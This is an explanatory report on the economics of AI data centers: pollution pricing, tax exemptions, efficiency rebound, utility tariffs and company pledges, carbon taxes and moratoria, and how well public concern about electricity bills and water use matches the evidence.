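
Suppose a data center pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 3 of those cents go toward fixed costs that don't rise with its use. If pollution damage is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price is 7 cents too low, and the national loss in the starting case falls from $1.25 billion to about $600 million. If carbon is valued at $50 a ton, the damage is about 4 cents, the price is only 1 cent too low, and the loss is trivial. A data center that gets a discount and pays nothing toward fixed costs pays too little under either damage estimate.

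The same two errors can occur when the AI company sells its service. For customers who pay per token, the price may already exceed social marginal cost, in which case a pollution charge that raised it further would discourage some worthwhile use. The $1.25 billion estimate ignores the AI companies' markups, so it is probably too high for these customers. It is probably too low for flat-rate subscribers.

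Borenstein and Bushnell still expect significant gains from making power plants pay for their emissions, because the charge would change which plants run and which ones companies build. They have doubts about passing the charge on to customers whose price is already too high.

### Tax exemptions

Many American states exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which makes computing cheaper whatever the price of electricity. A 6 percent sales tax on one of the Nvidia racks, which cost about $3 million each, would be $180,000, more than the rack's electricity costs in a year. Spread over five years, the exemption saves the owner $36,000 a year, or about 3 percent of the cost of computing.

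Such an exemption adds to the loss from unpriced pollution, because the additional computing it encourages also pollutes. If every data center had a tax saving of this size, the loss in the starting case would rise from $1.25 billion to more than $2 billion. The tax revenue a state gives up is separate from this loss. If a developer would have built in the state anyway, the exemption only moves money from taxpayers to the developer.

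Many economists would exempt all business equipment from sales tax, because taxing it raises the price of what the business sells, and customers may then pay sales tax on that product too. An exemption for data centers alone is harder to defend, because it draws investment toward them and away from industries that still pay the tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit data center incentives or attach conditions to them.

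### Efficiency and total use

Making AI more efficient could increase its total energy use, although technology companies often present efficiency as the solution. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power led people to use much more of it. Whether the same happens with AI depends on how strongly demand responds to price and on which costs fall.

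Suppose a new chip uses half as much electricity per token but costs as much as the old one. If electricity is 10 percent of the cost of computing, the price falls by 5 percent. With an elasticity of 1, use rises by about 5 percent, and total electricity use still falls by almost half.

If better software lets every server handle twice as many tokens with the same power, the chip cost and electricity use per token both halve, so the price can halve too. With an elasticity of 1, use then doubles and total electricity use doesn't change. Total electricity use falls by 29 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 15 percent if it is 1.2. Many efficiency gains in AI are of this type, so a large rebound is more likely than electricity's small share of the cost suggests.

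Total energy use has grown despite large efficiency gains. The workload of the world's data centers rose by 340 percent while their energy use rose by 20 to 70 percent, according to figures cited in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73 percent. Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency gains encouraged new uses, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025).

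Falling prices can't explain all of the growth in AI use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, it would become about 25 times cheaper between February 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, use on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion, an almost 14,000-fold increase. Falling prices alone could explain that increase only if the price elasticity of demand were about 3, far above any of the estimates. Use also grew because more people were discovering what AI could do and agents were using far more tokens per task.

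*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of long-run growth. Changing the price elasticity within the tested range moved electricity demand by no more than 5 percent, while assuming that demand rises faster with income increased it by about 150 percent by mid-century. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how total electricity use can keep rising even when efficiency makes it lower than it would otherwise be.

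People value the additional use that a rebound brings, so a rebound is not wasteful in itself. It adds to the deadweight loss when the price leaves out pollution, because some of the new uses are then worth less than the harm they do.

### Weighing the benefits of AI

Muller's comparison of the damage with AI's possible productivity gains is a strong argument against a ban. In the starting case, data centers cost about $250 billion a year to build and run, and a ban would prevent $25 billion of damage. A ban would therefore make sense only if the computing were worth less than about $275 billion a year.

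The argument does not show that AI should be free to pollute. Most of a task's benefit goes to whoever pays for it, and they already consider that benefit when deciding whether to buy. If a medical use of AI is worth $1,000 and does $1 of damage, it will continue when its user has to pay the extra dollar. A use that does the same damage but is worth only 50 cents more than its price will stop. However valuable the medical use is, stopping the second use is a gain, because the damage avoided is greater than the benefit lost.

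Some benefits do go to outsiders, and those belong in the calculation. AI can save energy in other industries, for example, which reduces pollution. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) expresses the change in a sector's energy use as

Δ*E* = *αE*[(1 − *η*)(1 + *r*) − 1] + *E*ₙ,

where *E* is the sector's energy use, *α* is the share of it that AI affects, *η* is the saving per unit of output, *r* is the growth in output that the lower cost encourages, and *E*ₙ is the energy used by new services that did not exist before AI. If AI cuts a building's energy use per unit of activity by 20 percent and activity rises by 10 percent, energy use falls by 12 percent. The paper cites savings of 8 to 40 percent from AI that manages buildings, but new services could use up the saving.

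Even a large benefit to people who aren't paying for the service is a poor reason to leave pollution unpriced. A data center that runs on wind power can do the same useful work as one that runs on coal, but free pollution rewards only the coal-powered one. A government that wants more of a particular use, such as medical research, can subsidize it directly and still charge for the pollution.

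## Ways to make AI bear its full costs

American regulators and technology companies have mostly tried to protect other customers' electricity bills, by making data centers pay for power lines and plants that those customers might otherwise fund. Pollution is a much larger unpaid cost. A national carbon tax on data centers would address most of it, but is only a proposal.

### Large-load tariffs

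A large-load tariff sets charges and contract terms for very large electricity customers. It is meant to keep costs from shifting to other customers, especially when a utility builds a line for a data center that then opens late, uses less power than promised or closes early. The contracts often run for 10 to 20 years, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026), a survey of the field. Some regulators also keep the cost of serving data centers in a separate account, so that it isn't included in the costs that households share.

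AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 to study how it could serve about 30 gigawatts of expected demand. In July 2025 PUCO (2025), the state's utility regulator, ordered it to adopt a data center tariff and lift the moratorium. A law firm's summary, Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, gives the main terms:

- The tariff applies to new data centers above 25 megawatts and to existing ones that expand by more than that.
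- A data center pays for up to 85 percent of the capacity in its contract even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65 percent.
- The contract lasts at least eight years after a start-up period of up to four years.
- A customer can leave early only after the fifth year following the start-up period, and must then pay three years of minimum charges.
- Companies without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves must put up more collateral.
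- A company that cancels its project, or delays it by more than a year, pays all the construction costs.

At the 85 percent minimum, the monthly charge for capacity is roughly

*B* = *r* × max(*D*, 0.85*K*),

where *r* is the charge per kilowatt, *D* is the most power the data center draws that month, and *K* is the capacity in its contract. Suppose *K* is 500 megawatts and *r* is $10. A data center that draws only 200 megawatts pays for 425, or $4.25 million a month instead of $2 million. Leaving early would cost it $153 million.

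The contract ends long before the equipment wears out. In the earlier example of a $100 million line that lasts 40 years, customers pay off $2.5 million of the construction cost each year. If the data center leaves after 12 years, $70 million is still unpaid, and other customers may have to cover it unless the utility finds a new user for the line.

Demand shrank quickly once developers had to commit money. Fifty customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). Developers of projects totaling about 13 gigawatts paid for an engineering study (Highland County Press, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working*). By February 2026, developers had signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts under the tariff. Including older agreements, AEP Ohio had nearly 18 gigawatts under contract (New Project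 Media, *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*).

AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. This is plausible, because a study costs only about $10,000 to $100,000 and more than half of the requested capacity disappeared at that step. The later drop from 13 to 5.6 gigawatts is harder to interpret, because some of the projects that dropped out may have been real ones that moved elsewhere. Ohio House's *Will President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledges tame rising electric bills* notes that the tariff covers only AEP Ohio's territory. The figures don't show how much money other customers saved.

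The terms have not kept the largest developers away. In October 2026 AEP Ohio's parent company said that its contracts with large customers across all its states had grown by 22 percent, to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. It also raised its five-year investment plan by 30 percent, to $100 billion (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*).

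Utilities earn a return on what they build, so some business customers distrust the tariff. An expert witness for the state's manufacturers testified that it could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). This could happen, for example, if guaranteed payments make it easier for a utility to justify lines the region doesn't need. The state's consumer advocate disagrees and defended the tariff before the Ohio Supreme Court in March 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

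AEP Ohio's tariff covers the cost of wires but not the cost of power. Ohio customers can choose their electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio buys power at auction for those who don't. If a huge data center left its supplier and joined this default service, households could pay more. An August 2026 order, described in The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026), requires data centers to give 180 days' notice before joining. It also requires AEP Ohio to buy their power separately and charge them the entire cost. But that power still comes from the same regional market, so a data center's demand can raise the wholesale price for everyone.

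Other utilities use similar terms. In 2025 Dominion proposed a rate class for Virginia customers above 25 megawatts, with a 14-year minimum contract and an exit fee, according to EPRI. A town that builds waterworks to meet a data center's demand on the hottest days could charge it for reserved capacity in the same way.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and company promises

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (March 2026) also targets electricity bills. In it, companies promise to pay for new power supply, new power lines and other grid upgrades, whether or not they use them. They also promise to invest in local jobs and, when possible, to lend their backup generators to the grid in a shortage.

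The first signers of the pledge were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Almost 200 others joined in July (Guillén 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*). The official White House site, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, now lists more than 300 organizations, including utilities that deliver much of the country's power, but not Anthropic.

The pledge has no penalties and no method for calculating the full cost. Companies promise to negotiate new rates "voluntarily", and 23 governors promise to apply the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". The governors of Virginia, Pennsylvania and New Jersey are not among them. The Kleinman Center's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reports that experts are deeply skeptical of a purely voluntary promise.

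The White House replies that the companies, utilities and states that determine power prices have now all made commitments. But a governor's signature doesn't change the rules a state commission must follow. R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* argues that these laws are the main obstacle, and that some rate increases are inevitable because of past policy and tight supply. Federal regulators oversee wholesale markets and interstate transmission, but they don't set rates for local wires in any state, as the economist Lynne Kiesling writes on her blog, Knowledge Problem.

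The pledge could still have an effect through state regulators. The head of Ohio's commission cited it when announcing the August order on default service. AEP Ohio has to follow that order whether or not a data center's owner has signed the pledge.

In *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, Plautz (2026) reports that Anthropic made the pledge on February 11, 2026, while the White House was discussing a similar one with large technology companies. Anthropic says it will pay higher monthly electricity charges to cover grid upgrades. Where new power plants are not ready, it says it will estimate how much its demand raises prices and cover the increase.

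In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt data center, covering the price increase would mean compensating existing buyers for the extra $700 million a year they pay, which would nearly triple the data center's own bill of $385 million. This would protect households well, but it would charge the data center far more than its power costs to supply. The size of the payment would depend on the estimated price increase. Anthropic says it will work with utilities and outside experts on that estimate, but its announcement gives no method.

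Some companies donate money instead. Five data center owners will give $17 million over five years to an AEP Ohio fund that helps customers with their bills (Payne, 2026, *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund*). That is $3.4 million a year, enough to give 34,000 households $100 each. The money helps recipients, but a fixed donation gives a data center no reason to use less power or to connect where the grid has spare capacity.

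### Supplying their own power

Kiesling prefers that technology companies fulfill the pledge's promise to "build, bring, or buy" power through long-term contracts rather than by owning power plants. Kiesling draws on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that a company should do a job itself only when finding, negotiating with and monitoring an outside supplier would cost more. Running a power plant takes specialized skills that software companies lack.

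Companies build their own plants anyway, in large part because it is faster. Kiesling writes in Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* that a high-voltage line routinely takes seven to ten years or more.

Having data centers supply their own power can protect household bills without making companies pay for the damage from their pollution. In Ohio, the Japanese company SoftBank plans about 10 gigawatts of data centers with about 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants, according to *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026). If the data centers used 10 gigawatts around the clock and average gas plants supplied all of it, they would emit about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 a ton, the damage would be $7.3 billion a year, more than a third of Muller's estimate of the climate damage from all American data centers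 in 2025.

Ramanan (2026), in *"Bring Your Own Power" Can’t Fix Data Centers’ Emissions Problem*, argues that without emissions limits, data centers that supply their own power could worsen local air and put state climate goals out of reach. Grid power would not necessarily be cleaner, because the grid's long-run marginal emission rate is somewhat higher than that of an average gas plant.

Self-supply also does less for other customers than it appears to, because all new plants compete for the same turbines and transformers. Liu and Mays (2026), in *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints*, modeled a region similar to PJM and a neighboring one that share a limited supply of equipment. In their model,

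*C* + *μ* = *P* + *γ*,

where *C* is the normal cost of new capacity, *μ* is the extra cost of scarce equipment, *P* is the capacity price in the market, and *γ* is what a data center pays above that price when it has to supply its own plant.

For the PJM region, they set *C* at $5,500 per megawatt per month and cap *P* at $8,250. Suppose scarcity adds $5,000, so that new capacity costs $10,500. A data center that buys in the capped market pays $8,250, which is $2,250 less than the capacity costs. If regulators require it to supply its own plant, it pays the full $10,500, and a data center for which the capacity is worth only $9,000 will stay out. Without the cap, the market price would already be $10,500 and the requirement would change almost nothing.

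Liu and Mays find that requiring self-supply can help when equipment is very scarce and regulators keep the price artificially low. In their model, the requirement has no effect on overall welfare when scarcity is low or moderate. It can also take equipment from a neighboring region that needs new plants too.

Data centers that leave the grid entirely create another problem because they contribute nothing to its fixed costs, although other customers don't have to pay for lines to these sites. In the earlier example of a utility with spare capacity, other customers would miss out on a gain of $56 million a year. By 2030, a meaningful share of new data centers may supply some or all of their own power, according to *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks* (Owens and Bazilian, 2026).

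### Ireland's rules

To connect to the grid in Ireland, a large new data center must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand, under a policy that the energy regulator adopted in December 2025. It must also match 80 percent of its yearly electricity use with additional renewable power from Ireland. Data centers used 21 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to official figures that Crampes and Estache cite, and for several years before the policy the grid operator had accepted almost no new ones around Dublin.

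The White House pledge has no equivalent of Ireland's renewable requirement. Power plants in Ireland also need EU carbon allowances, so a gas plant that serves a data center there pays something for its carbon emissions, while one in Ohio pays nothing. Because the EU caps total emissions, the Irish renewable rule may do more to help Ireland meet its own climate targets than to reduce Europe's total emissions.

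### Flexible demand

A data center that cuts its electricity use in the few hours of highest demand each year reduces the need for new power plants and lines, even if its total use for the year stays the same. This lowers the cost of expanding the grid, including the part that other customers would otherwise pay.

Suppose a 500-megawatt data center in PJM agrees to use 100 megawatts less in an emergency. At the capped capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, it saves about $11 million a year. At the chip rents described earlier, it loses about $263,000 of computing for each hour of cuts if the chips would have been busy, so the agreement saves money only if the cuts total less than about 42 hours a year. At the $554.72 price that PJM simulated without the cap, the agreement would still save money at 72 hours. The price cap protects households, but it also gives data centers less reason to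 be flexible. If the work can wait for chips that would otherwise be idle, the cuts cost the company much less.

Developers may value a faster grid connection more than lower capacity charges. *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a study with outside sponsors, puts the wait for a connection at three to seven years. It concludes that data centers can reach full operation years sooner if they accept occasional cuts to their grid power and provide some of their own capacity.

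Grid operators also need to know that a data center will make the cuts in power use it has promised. Liu and Mays examined an arrangement in which the system counts only 80 percent of a data center's peak demand. They found a modest benefit for society and almost no effect on the neighboring region, but warned that existing penalties may be too weak to make data centers report their flexibility honestly. Suppose a company saves $11 million a year by promising cuts it can't make, and expects a $20 million penalty once every four years. The penalty would average only $5 million a year.

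Companies that can move computing between regions may also do so wastefully. Brenner, Roald and Amin (2025), in *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting*, show that a large user can profit by moving work to a region where power costs more. Suppose a company uses 900 megawatts in one region, where the price is $60 per megawatt-hour, and 100 in another, where it is $80. If it moves 10 megawatts to the second region, the first no longer needs its $60 plant, and the price there falls to $40. The company's bill drops from $62,000 to $44,400 an hour, but generating the power for the same computing now costs $200 an hour more.

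### Computing prices that follow the grid

Most agreements on flexible demand involve only the data center and the utility. The people using the AI may notice slower service but have no reason to postpone their own work. In November 2026 Pyltsov and Zeng proposed setting the prices of computing and electricity together, so that users would pay more when either is scarce. Leaving out some smaller items, the price of a request in their model is

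*λ* = *e*(*v* + *h*) + *ag*,

where *e* is the energy the request uses, *v* is the local electricity price, *h* is the extra value of power when the data center has reached its own limit, *a* is the chip time, and *g* is the value of chip time when chips are scarce.

They tested this on a small model grid with three data centers. When they restricted the power lines into one site, the electricity price there rose from about $57 to $2,413 per megawatt-hour. For chatbot users near that site, the price of computing rose from 0.7 cents to 27 cents per million tokens. All the chat and agent requests still went through, because those users were willing to pay at least 40 cents. About 14 percent of the requests that could wait dropped out, and they came from the users who valued them least.

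The main obstacle is that companies would have to recover the cost of the chips another way, perhaps with a fixed monthly fee. Grid operators and AI companies would also have to share information. The model treats each hour separately, so it doesn't show how much work users would move to later hours. The price would include the cost of pollution only if power plants paid that cost.

### A carbon tax on data centers

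Matthew Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, proposes taxing data centers for the worldwide damage from their carbon emissions. At $190 a ton and the long-run emission rate, the tax would be about 9.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Before companies cut their emissions, it would raise up to about $20 billion a year, which is Muller's estimate of the annual climate damage.

Yglesias imagines a cancer shield that needs 100 terawatt-hours of new electricity to argue against judging AI by old climate targets. Governments set many of these targets before they expected so much demand for power. He argues that a valuable new use of electricity raises the best level of emissions for the world. He also argues that some critics call AI a bubble because they don't want to choose between the targets and a useful technology.

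The shield would cause about $9.3 billion of climate damage a year at the same rates. Cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year, so preventing those deaths would be worth about $6 trillion a year at $10 million per death. The shield's owners could easily pay the tax. AI is a harder case because it includes both valuable and nearly worthless uses.

Yglesias also thinks the tax could be popular because voters dislike data centers, even though they also dislike carbon taxes that they have to pay themselves. He points out that climate damage falls most heavily on people in the tropics, who are unlikely to share in any American plan to spread the gains from AI. The tax would reduce that damage but would not fix the unfairness, because the money would go to the American government unless Congress sent it abroad.

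A tax on one industry leaves other emissions unpriced. A factory that buys power from the same gas plant as a data center would pay no tax. The factory would have no reason to avoid a ton of emissions even if it could do so for $20, while the data center would spend up to $190 to avoid one. When data centers use less power, the price of power falls, which encourages untaxed customers to use more.

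If the tax depended on whose power a company buys, data centers could also avoid it without reducing emissions, by signing contracts with existing nuclear plants and dams and leaving the gas power to everyone else. Yglesias acknowledges that working out each data center's emissions is a technical problem, but thinks it can be solved and that the answer doesn't have to be perfect. A workable rule would probably have to give credit only for new clean plants, which brings back the difficulty of proving that a plant wouldn't have been built anyway. A tax on all power plants' emissions would avoid this problem, but voters have resisted that kind of carbon price.

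Companies might also move their computing abroad, where the same emissions do the same climate damage. Yglesias would penalize American companies that use data centers in foreign countries without a carbon price, but this would not stop foreign companies from building there. The tax would raise the total cost of computing by only about 9 percent, so the incentive to move is weaker than the size of the tax suggests. Some projects would probably still move, and if they moved to countries with dirtier grids, they would undo part of the tax's benefit.

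### Moratoria

A moratorium temporarily stops new data centers, so it limits every cost they cause locally. It also gives regulators time to write rules before anyone builds equipment that will last 40 years. In Ohio the regulatory case alone took 14 months. If AEP Ohio had started building for all 30 gigawatts in 2023, other customers might have had to pay for lines nobody needed.

A firm limit can also be safer than a price when a small excess does great harm, as in a town whose water system is close to failing on hot days. A water charge set slightly too low might lead to a shortage that a limit would prevent. The economist Martin Weitzman made the general argument in 1974.

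But a moratorium also blocks data centers that are worth far more than the harm they do. In the earlier starting case, a full charge for pollution would reduce computing by about 10 percent. A ban on new data centers would also block the other 90 percent of the computing they would have done. It would leave existing data centers free to pollute at no charge, and might raise their profits by protecting them from competition. ITIF calls bans and caps blunt responses to problems that have technical solutions, and argues that governments should make it easier for every kind of project to connect to the grid.

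A local moratorium may move a project to the next county or state, which helps a town that is short of water but does nothing for the climate. A short pause with a clear purpose, such as finishing a tariff, is the easiest kind to justify. Even that kind can drag on. AEP Ohio's pause lasted more than two years and ended on the regulator's order.

### Which remedies reach the user

| Remedy | Main cost it targets | Effect on the price of one more use |
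|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | Lines and plants built for one customer | Little, because most of the charge is fixed |
| Pledge and company promises | Higher bills for other customers | Little |
| Self-supply | New power plants | Small, and only if the company passes on its costs |
| Flexible demand | Capacity for peak hours | None, though service may slow down |
| Computing prices that follow the grid | Scarce power and chips | Direct, if the user pays those prices |
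| Carbon tax on data centers | Climate damage | Small for customers who pay per token, usually none on flat-rate plans |
| Moratorium | All local costs of new sites | Indirect, because computing becomes scarcer |

A minimum payment or an exit fee costs the data center the same amount whether users send a million prompts or a billion. These charges can influence where companies build and how many sites they reserve, but they have little effect on the price of a prompt. A carbon tax rises with each kilowatt-hour, so an AI company could pass it on to users in the price of each prompt.

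A moratorium could raise prices for users by much more if demand kept growing and there were no data centers to put new chips in. The extra money would go to the owners of existing data centers, not to the people who breathe the pollution or pay for the grid.

Most users would never notice a carbon tax, but that matters little because the company chooses the power supply and the site, and those choices offer the largest savings. Peak demand also depends on users, since often only they know whether an agent's task could wait until midnight, but subscribers on flat-rate plans pay the same either way.

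## Whether public concern matches the evidence

Public blame of data centers has grown much faster than any measured effect on Americans' electricity bills. In August 2025, 28 percent of registered voters put "a lot" of the blame for rising electricity prices on new data centers. By May 2026, 53 percent did, according to polls described in Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. Most studies of past prices find an effect of only a few dollars a month, but they cover few of the newest data centers. Blaming data centers a lot is reasonable in parts of the PJM region, where they probably caused more than half of a sharp rise in bills in 2025.

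### How the polls differ

The share of people who blame data centers depends heavily on the question. Heatmap asked voters whether they blamed each of about a dozen possible causes "a lot," "a little" or "not at all." In a March 2026 poll for The Center Square, a news service, voters apparently chose a single answer, and only 15 percent chose AI data centers. Another 22 percent said companies were using data centers as an excuse to raise profits. By contrast, Tampa Free Press' *Lights Out?* reports that 69 percent of voters blamed AI data centers in Morning Consult tracking polls, up 15 points since October 2025.

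In Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (2026), 43 percent of adults who said their home energy costs had risen called data centers' energy use a major reason. This widely quoted figure amounts to about 32 percent of all adults, because Pew put the question only to the roughly 75 percent who reported higher costs. More of those asked, 64 percent, blamed utilities' desire to make more money.

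Pew also asked a broader question in January 2026 and again in July and August. The table uses figures from Kennedy (2026), *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*.

| Adults who say data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Nearby residents' quality of life | 30% | 49% | +19 |
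| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Opposition to nearby data centers has grown even faster. Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reports Heatmap's finding that the share of voters opposed to one near their home rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in early 2026 and 71 percent in May. By August 2026 it was 75 percent, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 percent opposed a local data center in March, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant.

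A May 2026 poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that 38 percent of respondents supported a data center near their home and 34 percent opposed it. Most other polls that year put opposition between 65 and 75 percent, so this one is probably an outlier, though nobody has explained the gap.

Few people formed these views by living near a data center. Fortune (2026) reports that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one, but only 8 percent are sure there is one near their home. Public blame for higher prices also doesn't closely match the evidence on bills. Data centers topped Heatmap's list of causes in every region except the West, although their clearest effect on bills is in the PJM region.

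### Errors that made the problem look larger

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* said that a Google data center planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population, which was too high by a factor of a thousand. A Chilean government document had labeled residents' water use as liters when the figures were in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. Hao (2025) corrected the comparison after Andy Masley questioned it. The 88,000 residents of Cerrillos used 5.10 billion liters in 2019, and the data center could have used 5.33 billion liters a year, about 5 percent more.

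Hao and Masley still disagree about the corrected figure, which assumes that Google's planned data center would draw its permitted maximum of 169 liters a second all year. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts its likely use at about 22 percent of what residents use. Hao kept the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to reduce it and because companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it requested 48 percent more for three sites in Spain. The maximum is the right number for planning how much water a town must be able to supply, but it probably overstates the site's annual use. Google dropped the plan after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

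The only systematic check of news coverage found that errors spread when reporters repeat a number without its source. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 articles from a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025. Of these, 53 repeated the old figure of 3 watt-hours per query or the comparison with ten Google searches, and only 5 urged caution. Reporters had only estimates because Google had not yet published its measurement, but three-quarters of the articles gave a per-query figure without citing a source or without mentioning its uncertainty. Nobody seems to have checked news coverage of water use or electricity bills in the same way.

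Nine of the articles also repeated a claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars in their lifetimes. The claim comes from a 2019 estimate of 284 metric tons for an unusually large automated search for a better model design. The claim greatly overstated the emissions from ordinary training at the time. But Meta reports 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 models, 40 times as much, so the claim now understates the emissions from training a large model.

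Another popular claim, that writing a short email with AI uses a bottle of water, comes from a 2024 Washington Post article that put the amount at 519 milliliters. Outlets such as Fortune repeated it. Shaolei Ren, the engineering professor who made the estimate, told Sentient Media that it was the best estimate possible at the time. Masley thinks a miscalculation made it 50 to 250 times too high (*I might have found the specific way*). Google's later measurement implies about 0.7 milliliters for a typical prompt, including an allowance for the water power plants use.

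Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in June 2026 that electricity bills near large data centers had risen by "as much as 267%" in five years. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026) traces the number, which CBS News and Fortune had also reported as an increase in bills, to a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices at individual points on the grid. Electricity supply makes up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, so a 267 percent rise in the entire supply cost would raise the bill by 80 to 134 percent. Utilities also buy power at many points and average the cost. Average residential prices rose 42 percent nationally over about the same period, for many reasons.

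News stories that mention data centers and water rose from about 8,000 in 2021 to more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026, according to *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026). Reporters have little firm evidence to rely on. When Masanet took a single American case and applied the range of methods researchers have used, the results differed by a factor of 24.

Masley thinks that years of misleading coverage explain most of the backlash. But he chose the headlines he lists, and some describe real problems, such as the turbines in Memphis. A study of local politics, *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), gives his view mixed support. It concludes that residents are more likely to stop a data center where local news outlets are strong, but councils adopted restrictions at similar rates with and without news coverage.

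### Errors that made it look smaller

Some writers have used data that end too early to argue that data centers aren't to blame for rising electricity bills. AEI, a think tank, calls data centers "poor scapegoats" and cites the finding that growth in electricity use was associated with lower prices from 2019 to 2024. Because that finding covers only the years through 2024, it can't show what caused the higher bills in the PJM region in June 2025.

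NCEA presents the University of Southern California study under the heading "Don't Blame the Data Centers." It says the study's retail data run through 2025, but a footnote describes a sample of utilities from 2015 to 2024. If the price data also stop in 2024, this study doesn't cover the jump in PJM bills either. NCEA adds that planned data centers "cannot be blamed for what has already occurred," which is wrong for PJM, because its capacity auctions rely on demand forecasts. NCEA also misreports Pew's 43 percent as a share of all people.

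Using data up to 2025, Masley concludes in *Data centers & electricity* that data centers had not affected the national average bill, but warns that they might later. Later studies have estimated small effects in both directions, so "no effect" is too confident. The national average includes millions of PJM customers, so data centers could have left it unchanged only if they lowered bills elsewhere.

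Politicians make mistakes in this direction too. Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, said a new state law "ensures" that data centers will not raise utility rates. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because the law requires only that certain rates "reasonably ensure" that large data centers pay their own costs, and it exempts cooperatives and city-owned utilities.

Claims about AI's benefits can be as badly sourced as claims about its harms. Luccioni and colleagues traced the popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent to reports by Boston Consulting Group, one of which Google commissioned. The consultants extrapolated from their experience with individual clients to the whole world and didn't show the calculation.

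### The case that concern is overblown

A typical chat prompt uses so little electricity and water that people have no practical reason to feel guilty about sending one. Producing a hamburger takes more than 400 gallons of water, according to a figure in Undark, and about 2.2 million prompts use the same amount, including the water for power plants. These per-prompt figures are little help in deciding whether a town should welcome a data center, because the town has to deal with the site's total demand. A 500-megawatt site could answer about 1.7 billion prompts an hour. The case against guilt is also weaker for agents, since one heavy user can consume a thousand times as much electricity as an ordinary chatbot user.

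AI uses about 2 percent of the country's electricity, which is good evidence that it isn't draining the country's resources. But even a small share can raise prices a lot when supply is tight. In the earlier capacity auction example, 5 percent more demand raised the price from $50 to $300. Some states also have a much higher share than the national average. Data centers use about 5 percent of the country's electricity but more than 20 percent of Virginia's.

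Comparisons with golf courses and hamburgers show that people worry about some uses of water far more than others. They can help a government decide where to act first, and Masley uses them well for that purpose. But they don't show that a data center pays its full costs. If a golf course and a data center both pay too little for scarce water, the sensible remedy is to charge both more.

It is mostly true that data centers pay their bills, which answers the complaint that they get electricity for free. But those bills may not cover the cost of new power lines, and most include little or nothing for pollution.

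### The case that it is justified

Rapid growth is a good reason not to rely on today's small totals. Bove (2026) reports in *Americans’ AI hate wave might just be gathering steam* that data centers' share of American electricity rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent in 2023. Bove also describes a modeling study projecting that average wholesale costs could rise by 6 to 29 percent by 2030, and by up to 57 percent in Virginia. According to the headline, "power costs" could rise by more than half, which readers could easily take to mean their bills. If supply is 30 to 50 percent of a bill, a 57 percent increase in wholesale costs would raise the bill by 17 to 29 percent.

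Growth alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. If data centers paid for their power plants, power lines and pollution, rapid growth would mean that people found AI worth those costs. The forecasts are also uncertain, as AEP Ohio found when most of the demand it expected disappeared.

Timing alone can't show that data centers raised electricity bills, though many people blame them because bills rose as data centers spread. Fuel prices, storms and old power lines were raising bills at the same time. Heatmap notes that the average price of electricity rose 21 percent between November 2020 and November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case that data centers raised bills is much stronger in PJM, where the market's monitor has estimated their effect separately.

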